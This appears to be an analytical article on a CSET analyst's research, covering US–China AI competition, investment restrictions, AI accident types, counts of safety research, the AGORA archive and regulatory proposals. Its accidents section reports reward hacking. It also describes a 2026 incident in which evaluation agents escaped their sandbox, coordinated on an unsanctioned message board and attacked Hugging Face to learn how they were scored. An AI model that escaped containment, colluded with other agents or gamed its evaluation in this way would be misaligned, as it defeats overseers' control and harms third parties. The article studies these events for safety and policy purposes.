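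The argument depends mostly on the last two premises. If they are right, a lead can be real and lasting and still give little advantage. But Arnold showed only that dependence and slow procurement *could* cancel a lead, and he did not estimate how often they do. Dependence can also favor the United States, since the same testimony lists American control of "chokepoint" technologies among the country's strengths.

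Six months earlier, in an article for Brookings, he had sounded more relaxed. "Don't panic about China", he wrote, because China's AI abilities were "still often oversold" and policymakers who misjudged them might rush into harmful measures. The two positions are compatible, since the article also warned against complacency and the testimony also opposed sweeping restrictions. But there is some tension between them, because a lead in investment is a weak reason for calm if investment is such a limited guide to advantage and evidence on China is so incomplete.

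### Models and computing power in 2025 and 2026

Later evidence on AI models supports the testimony better than the advice. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published in May 2025, estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind American ones and catching up. By March 2026 the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed to 2.7 percent, according to AI Index figures in The Bamboo Works, and the lead depended on the ranking used. The gap narrowed while American companies were attracting 14 to 20 times as much private investment as Chinese companies.

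The investment ratio is therefore a poor guide to how good each country's models are, partly because the totals omit important developers. Alibaba, for instance, is a listed company, so its spending on its Qwen models does not appear in the CSET series. Companies that are behind can also learn from those ahead. Recorded Future found evidence that Chinese companies had got around the terms of service of foreign platforms to train their own models on the output of other models, a practice called distillation. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation, it also depends on American companies continuing to advance, so a small gap in test scores does not mean that China could take the lead on its own.

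Recorded Future judged that China still had trouble making the most advanced chips and was unlikely to meet its fast-growing demand for AI processors. Arnold had expected this kind of lead in computing power to last. His claim that leads vanish quickly has therefore held up for models, but much less well for the hardware that runs them.

The gap between the United States and China is far smaller in infrastructure spending than in venture capital, because much of the infrastructure money comes from large companies and, in China, from the state. Recorded Future cites a projection of more than $320 billion for American AI capital expenditure in 2025, between three and four times Bank of America's forecast for China. The two forecasts may not cover quite the same things, and Chinese companies may get less computing power for their money if they cannot buy the best chips.

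Recorded Future expected that the country to benefit most from AI would be the one whose government and businesses were better able to use it, but could not tell which country was ahead. China led in patents for generative AI applications in many industries, and Chinese companies were more likely to release their models openly, which helps others adopt them. Neither fact shows how well an army or a ministry uses AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry.

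Arnold's call for calm has not been refuted. Recorded Future thought China unlikely to overtake the United States for any sustained period by 2030, and found no area, from talent to chips, where China clearly led. But the suggestion that a U.S. lead in investment shows China's abilities are oversold has held up poorly.

### Whether to restrict American investment in China

The commission's hearing was about American investment in Chinese companies. Arnold said Chinese technology firms needed capital but could get it at home. "Capital, particularly American capital, is not currently a limiting factor", he said.

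Arnold's evidence was mostly about the scale of foreign investment. Foreign direct investment in China's whole information technology sector was about $11 billion in 2018, while Chinese AI companies alone raised over $12 billion in disclosed venture capital and private equity. Between 2016 and 2020, foreign companies made 780 venture investments in China, 256 of them by American companies, compared with more than 5,000 by companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The number of deals by American companies also fell, from 75 in 2018 to 43 in 2020.

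Arnold found few foreign investors in the listed companies he examined. The largest non-Chinese shareholder in iFlyTek, a speech recognition company, owned 0.22 percent, and the largest in Hikvision, which makes surveillance equipment, owned 0.5 percent. Total foreign ownership was higher. If Americans had to sell their shares, Arnold expected other investors to buy them. He thought a strategic company was unlikely to run short of money, but expected the Chinese state to fund it if it did.

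Arnold therefore opposed broad restrictions. Almost any Chinese technology company has some tie to the state, so it is hard to tell dangerous companies from harmless ones. Broad restrictions would also deprive American investors of good returns. He favoured narrow restrictions, agreed with allies so that their investors did not take the Americans' place. To design them, officials would need to know which deals were under way, what expertise the investor might pass on and whether the Chinese company could get it elsewhere. He knew of no office that could answer these questions, and wanted the government to build one.

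Arnold worried more about the expertise investors provide than about their money. A venture investor may give a company technical advice and introduce it to customers, and he thought restrictions would be useful mainly where they stopped such help. He also supported barring investment in companies that violate human rights, though he did not expect this to slow China's technological progress. He thought attracting skilled people to the United States would do more for national security than any of these measures.

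Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, gave the commission a more alarming account. He argued that ordinary American savings were supporting "military-civil fusion", China's policy of combining military and civilian resources (Picarsic, 2021). A popular Vanguard index fund had held shares in Hikvision and in Lier Chemical, a pesticide maker whose controlling shareholder belongs to a research academy that works on China's nuclear weapons. Private funds with money from American pension schemes and foundations invested alongside Chinese guidance funds, and no law required them to disclose these investments.

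Picarsic's examples show that the connections exist but not that the money made a difference, which was Arnold's point. An index fund usually buys a company's shares from other investors, so the company receives nothing from the purchase.

Picarsic also argued that when American savers and fund managers profit from Chinese military suppliers, they gain a reason to oppose sanctions on those suppliers. Arnold's figures are not evidence against this argument, because such opposition could weaken American policy even if China never needed the money. It is hard to say by how much, and Picarsic offered no measure.

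The two witnesses disagreed more about the danger than about the remedies. Both wanted more information and cooperation with allies, and Picarsic also accepted that different Chinese firms pose different threats. He went further and asked for mandatory disclosure, limits on investment that directly supports the Chinese military, and a debate in Congress about China's normal trade status.

The United States later adopted fairly narrow restrictions. In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which covers American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. They prohibit some deals and require investors to report others, which gives the government part of the information Arnold wanted. They largely exempt publicly traded shares, so they do little about the index funds that troubled Picarsic.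 Their effect on China's progress is hard to isolate because American investment there was already falling before 2021.

Chinese companies have since come close to the best American models with a small fraction of the venture capital, which fits Arnold's view that American money was not what held them back. But his claim was about 2021, when he described the most advanced models as costing millions of dollars to develop. In 2025, AI infrastructure companies worldwide raised $109 billion in venture capital. With costs on that scale, a lack of capital may now limit Chinese developers, even though it did not when he testified.

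## AI accidents, safety research and AI law

Besides measuring AI investment, Arnold wrote about how AI fails, how much research goes into preventing failures, and what the law can do about them. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, warned that many people were worrying about deliberate misuse, such as attacks by drone swarms, while governments, companies and armies prepared to put fragile software into critical systems.

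They expected AI to cause more accidents than nuclear power or the space shuttle had, because it would be used almost everywhere and people tend to trust a system that usually works. Flawed systems might also stay in use for a long time. Banks and government agencies still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1960.

### How AI systems fail

Arnold and Toner sorted failures into three types, following a framework from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

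A failure of robustness happens when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In one of their scenarios, an American missile defence system can launch interceptors without human approval, because a delay of a few seconds could make them miss. Unusual atmospheric conditions cause a glare over the Bering Strait, and the system mistakes it for a series of missile launches and fires. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. The scenario draws on a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet officer decided that his computer's warning was false.

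In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. Arnold and Toner imagined a chip factory whose managers tell their software to "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". The software overheats the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it cannot have an outage. Researchers call this reward hacking and have often seen it in the laboratory. In one video game, an AI-controlled boat learned to set itself on fire to earn points.

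A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running. In the example, software directs New York's ambulances to hospitals with free beds and performs very well until New Year's Day, when it starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing because the software's odd decisions have worked out before and, as one of them explains, they "just figured the AI knew what it was doing".

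The types overlap. The missile defence system misreads the glare, which is a failure of robustness, but the disaster also happens because nobody can stop the launch in time.

Arnold and Toner named five conditions that make serious accidents more likely. The first is competitive pressure, which leads organisations to cut corners on testing and training. Their example, which didn't involve machine learning, was the 737 MAX. Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. The other conditions are complex systems in which one error sets off others, systems too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places, so that a single flaw can cause many accidents at once.

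These are plausible, but the evidence for them is a collection of cases. The brief contains no accident rates, so it cannot show which condition matters most.

It makes four recommendations to the US government:

- Collect reports of accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. The government could offer companies confidentiality or make some reports compulsory.
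- Pay for more AI safety research, which received "almost none" of the billions that government and industry were spending on AI.
- Develop standards and ways of testing AI, including a national testbed where public and private systems could undergo stress tests.
- Work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same risks.

The European Union has since acted on the first idea. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the scope of this duty is uncertain and depends on how regulators interpret the definition of a serious incident.

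### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 can be used to test the three types, though Arnold and Toner did not make this comparison themselves. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

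This was most clearly a failure of assurance, because OpenAI did not keep the agents isolated. Specification probably failed too. Agents that attack another company to learn about the scoring are pursuing something other than what the evaluation's designers wanted, although METR's finding about motive is tentative. Robustness explains little, because the danger came from agents that worked well, and nothing in METR's account suggests that strange inputs made them malfunction.

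Arnold and Toner anticipated part of this in their brief. They warned that a system might learn to resist control, and they listed the use of many copies of a model as a risk. But they were thinking of copies that share a flaw, such as self-driving cars with the same faulty vision software. The agents in July cooperated, which is a different danger that testing a single copy could miss.

The case was one of several. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks. The political response showed the competitive pressure that Arnold and Toner had described. Sinkewicz (2026) reported that President Trump considered tighter AI controls but warned against falling behind China.

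### How much AI research is about safety

The brief's claim that safety received almost no funding was hard to check. ETO released a related measure, the number of published articles on safety, in April 2024, when Arnold was its analytic lead.

ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from its database of scholarly literature. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), an article counted if experts "would consider [it] highly relevant to the topic". ETO chose a broad definition that included work on fairness, gender bias and explaining a model's decisions, as well as attacks that corrupt training data. The model sometimes includes irrelevant articles, and the count omits unpublished research and articles that appeared only in Chinese.

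ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output roughly quadrupled over the period. Safety articles were influential among researchers, averaging 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

Semafor noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. CSET's funder therefore had an interest in a finding that safety research was scarce, but the wide definition makes that finding less likely because it makes the field look larger. A stronger objection is that companies do much of their safety work in private. The 2 percent is also a share of articles, not money, so it supports the brief's claim only indirectly.

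In an update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the total for 2018 to 2023 rose to about 45,000 articles, still about 2 percent of AI research. ETO's Research Almanac has since moved on to 2019 to 2024. The American share fell sharply with each edition:

| Period | Safety articles | American share | Chinese share | American share of most-cited articles | Articles with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
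| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | About 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | About 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 11,829 |

The first two figures in the last column, and the total for 2019 to 2024, are derived from ETO's percentages.

Faster growth elsewhere explains some of the decline. Between 2019 and 2024, annual output grew by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. But this cannot explain why the *number* of American articles fell between the last two editions. The newer edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, when American output was well above its 2019 level, so the number should have risen.

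ETO does not explain the fall. It may have revised its data or its model, or more articles may now lack information about where their authors work, which would lower every country's share. The three percentages are therefore poor evidence of an American decline, although the growth rates in the latest edition suggest that other countries are catching up.

The share of accepted papers about safety at the leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. These figures come from 55,794 papers, which a language model classified by title and abstract.

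That count defines safety more narrowly than ETO does, putting fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate categories. A narrower definition should produce a smaller share, and for the earlier years it does. From 2019 to 2023, just under 1 percent of the conference papers were about safety, about half of ETO's figure for nearly the same period. The conference share did not reach 4.2 percent until 2024, and it then nearly doubled in two years. Much of the apparent conflict between 2 and 8 percent therefore arises because the figures cover different years. ETO's method also averages six years, which hides a recent rise.

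The samples differ as well. ETO's database covers AI research of every kind and quality, while the conferences accept a select group of papers by machine learning specialists. The conference figures also exclude the preprints, workshop papers and blog posts where much safety work appears. They are good evidence that elite researchers now take safety more seriously, but they don't measure safety's share of all AI research.

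### AGORA

Arnold was also the first author of the 2024 paper that introduced AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. AGORA is a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that teams at Georgetown and Purdue University work on. It includes most federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, most AI executive orders from the same period, and documents from other jurisdictions.

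AGORA includes a document only if it deals directly and substantively with the development, deployment or use of AI. General laws adapted for AI can qualify, but AGORA normally leaves out those that affect AI only incidentally. Each entry records the document's issuer, type and date of enactment. Tags identify the risks and harms the document addresses and the policies it adopts. AGORA also divides the text into segments, each containing a coherent provision, so that a researcher can find one clause in a long bill.

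*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about AI policy using the AGORA archive, which then had 947 documents and 7,893 segments. The system searches the archive for relevant passages and gives them to a small language model. On 300 test questions, the small model scored 0.581 for accuracy without the archive and 0.605 with it. After the researchers trained both the search tool and the model for the task, the score fell to 0.559. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.777 without the archive or a web search.

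One cause was that AGORA did not yet contain some of the recent policies the questions concerned, so the search returned older documents on similar subjects and the model answered confidently from those. The model also confused countries whose laws use similar language. Gaps in the archive could also mislead anyone searching it by hand, if they assume that a law doesn't exist because AGORA doesn't contain it.

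By September 2026 the archive had passed 1,000 documents. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared the attention each sector received in 684 federal documents from the archive with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable the sectors were to AI risks. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the documents. Public administration and national security received a lot of attention. Finance and healthcare received less, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable. Most documents that mentioned a sector or a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

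This apparent gap in regulation may not be real, because finance and healthcare have extensive rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, and AGORA excludes most of them. Hung and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and also that they counted proposed laws alongside enacted ones. Their results describe what federal AI documents discuss and don't measure how well the law protects people.

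### Making existing law work

The laws missing from AGORA are the ones Arnold had emphasised a year before its launch. Arnold and Musser (2023), in *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure*, rejected the common view that AI was almost unregulated. Micah Musser, a former CSET analyst, was then a law student. The article appeared in *Lawfare*, which publishes on law and national security.

They argued that laws usually address harms, whatever technology causes them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, presumes discrimination if one group passes a selection process at less than 80 percent of another group's rate, whether a manager or an algorithm does the selecting. The Food and Drug Administration had likewise used its existing powers over medical devices to set conditions for software that detects lesions.

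Arnold and Musser then asked why regulators had done so little. Agencies were still learning about AI and were cautious about applying old laws to it, but Arnold and Musser thought procedure might matter more. A good law may have little effect if only an overstretched agency can sue, or if a case costs more than a victim can afford.

Arnold and Musser supported this with historical examples. In the 1970s Congress let private citizens sue polluters, and in 1991 it let people who received illegal telemarketing calls sue the callers. In the nineteenth century, injured workers had the right to sue their employers but could seldom use it until states created simpler compensation systems. Arnold and Musser wanted lawmakers to settle several questions for AI before writing new rules, or at least at the same time: who may enforce the law, whether victims can act together, who has to prove what, and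 whether they can obtain the company's records.

This is a useful corrective to proposals that focus on algorithms and computing power. However, the history doesn't show how much procedure mattered on its own, because workers' compensation also changed the substance of the law by removing the need to prove that the employer was at fault. Arnold and Musser say little about the drawbacks of wider access to the courts, such as weak claims that companies settle to avoid a trial.

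California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Foreseeability is a familiar idea in negligence law, but the plaintiff is a state with ample resources, so even a victory would not show that ordinary victims can use the courts.

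### Doomers, ethicists and self-regulation

A year after the article with Musser, Arnold and Toner (2024) described, in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, two camps that both wanted regulation but spent much of their energy attacking each other. "Doomers" fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. "Ethicists" care more about present harms, such as surveillance and poor working conditions for the people who label data. Meanwhile, technology companies were persuading Washington to do very little.

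Arnold and Toner looked for policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. They wanted government to hire more experts and fund better ways of measuring AI's abilities and risks. They said independent auditors should examine AI companies, which should not be "grading their own homework", and a public body should oversee the auditors. They also called for disclosure rules for high-stakes systems, clear legal liability and a public system for tracking incidents, this time with powers to investigate.

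The list is sensible, but the two camps can agree on an item and still disagree about the details. Both may want audits, for example, but disagree over whether an auditor should look for biased hiring decisions or for signs that a model could help build a weapon. It is also unclear how much the feud mattered, since Arnold and Toner themselves say that regulating AI against the industry's wishes was always going to be difficult.

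In July 2025 Arnold took a more industry-friendly line. He and Adrian Thinnyun argued in *The National Interest* for industry-led self-regulation focused on learning from experience, as CSET's *Why Donald Trump’s AI Strategy Needs More Safeguards* (2025) summarises. Their model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They hoped a similar body could prevent a public backlash and make AI safe enough to spread widely.

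The idea is attractive because companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and one company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives competitors a reason to help prevent it. It is also compatible with the earlier demand for outside audits, provided the inspectors are independent of the company they inspect.

But INPO supplements government regulators, and AI has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator. According to another article in Lawfare, voluntary self-regulation lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and competing laboratories will keep sacrificing safety at the margin unless they have a way to coordinate. Arnold and Toner put this competitive pressure first among their risk factors in 2021. It was probably weaker among the utilities that founded INPO, most of which had regional monopolies.

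Even the nuclear model is now under strain. Camacho (2026) reported in April, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO, which is voluntary. A new AI company in a hurry would have at least as much reason to stay out of a similar body for AI.

Some later proposals keep the industry's expertise but add a government supervisor. In June, Walker (2026) set out Google's support for an industry-backed standards body under federal oversight in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The brokerage industry funds that authority, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Such a body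 would address much of the objection if membership were compulsory, though Google's version relies on voluntary audits.

It still might not prevent the backlash that worried Thinnyun and Arnold. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue that many Americans already distrust AI and that only swift legislation can restore their trust.
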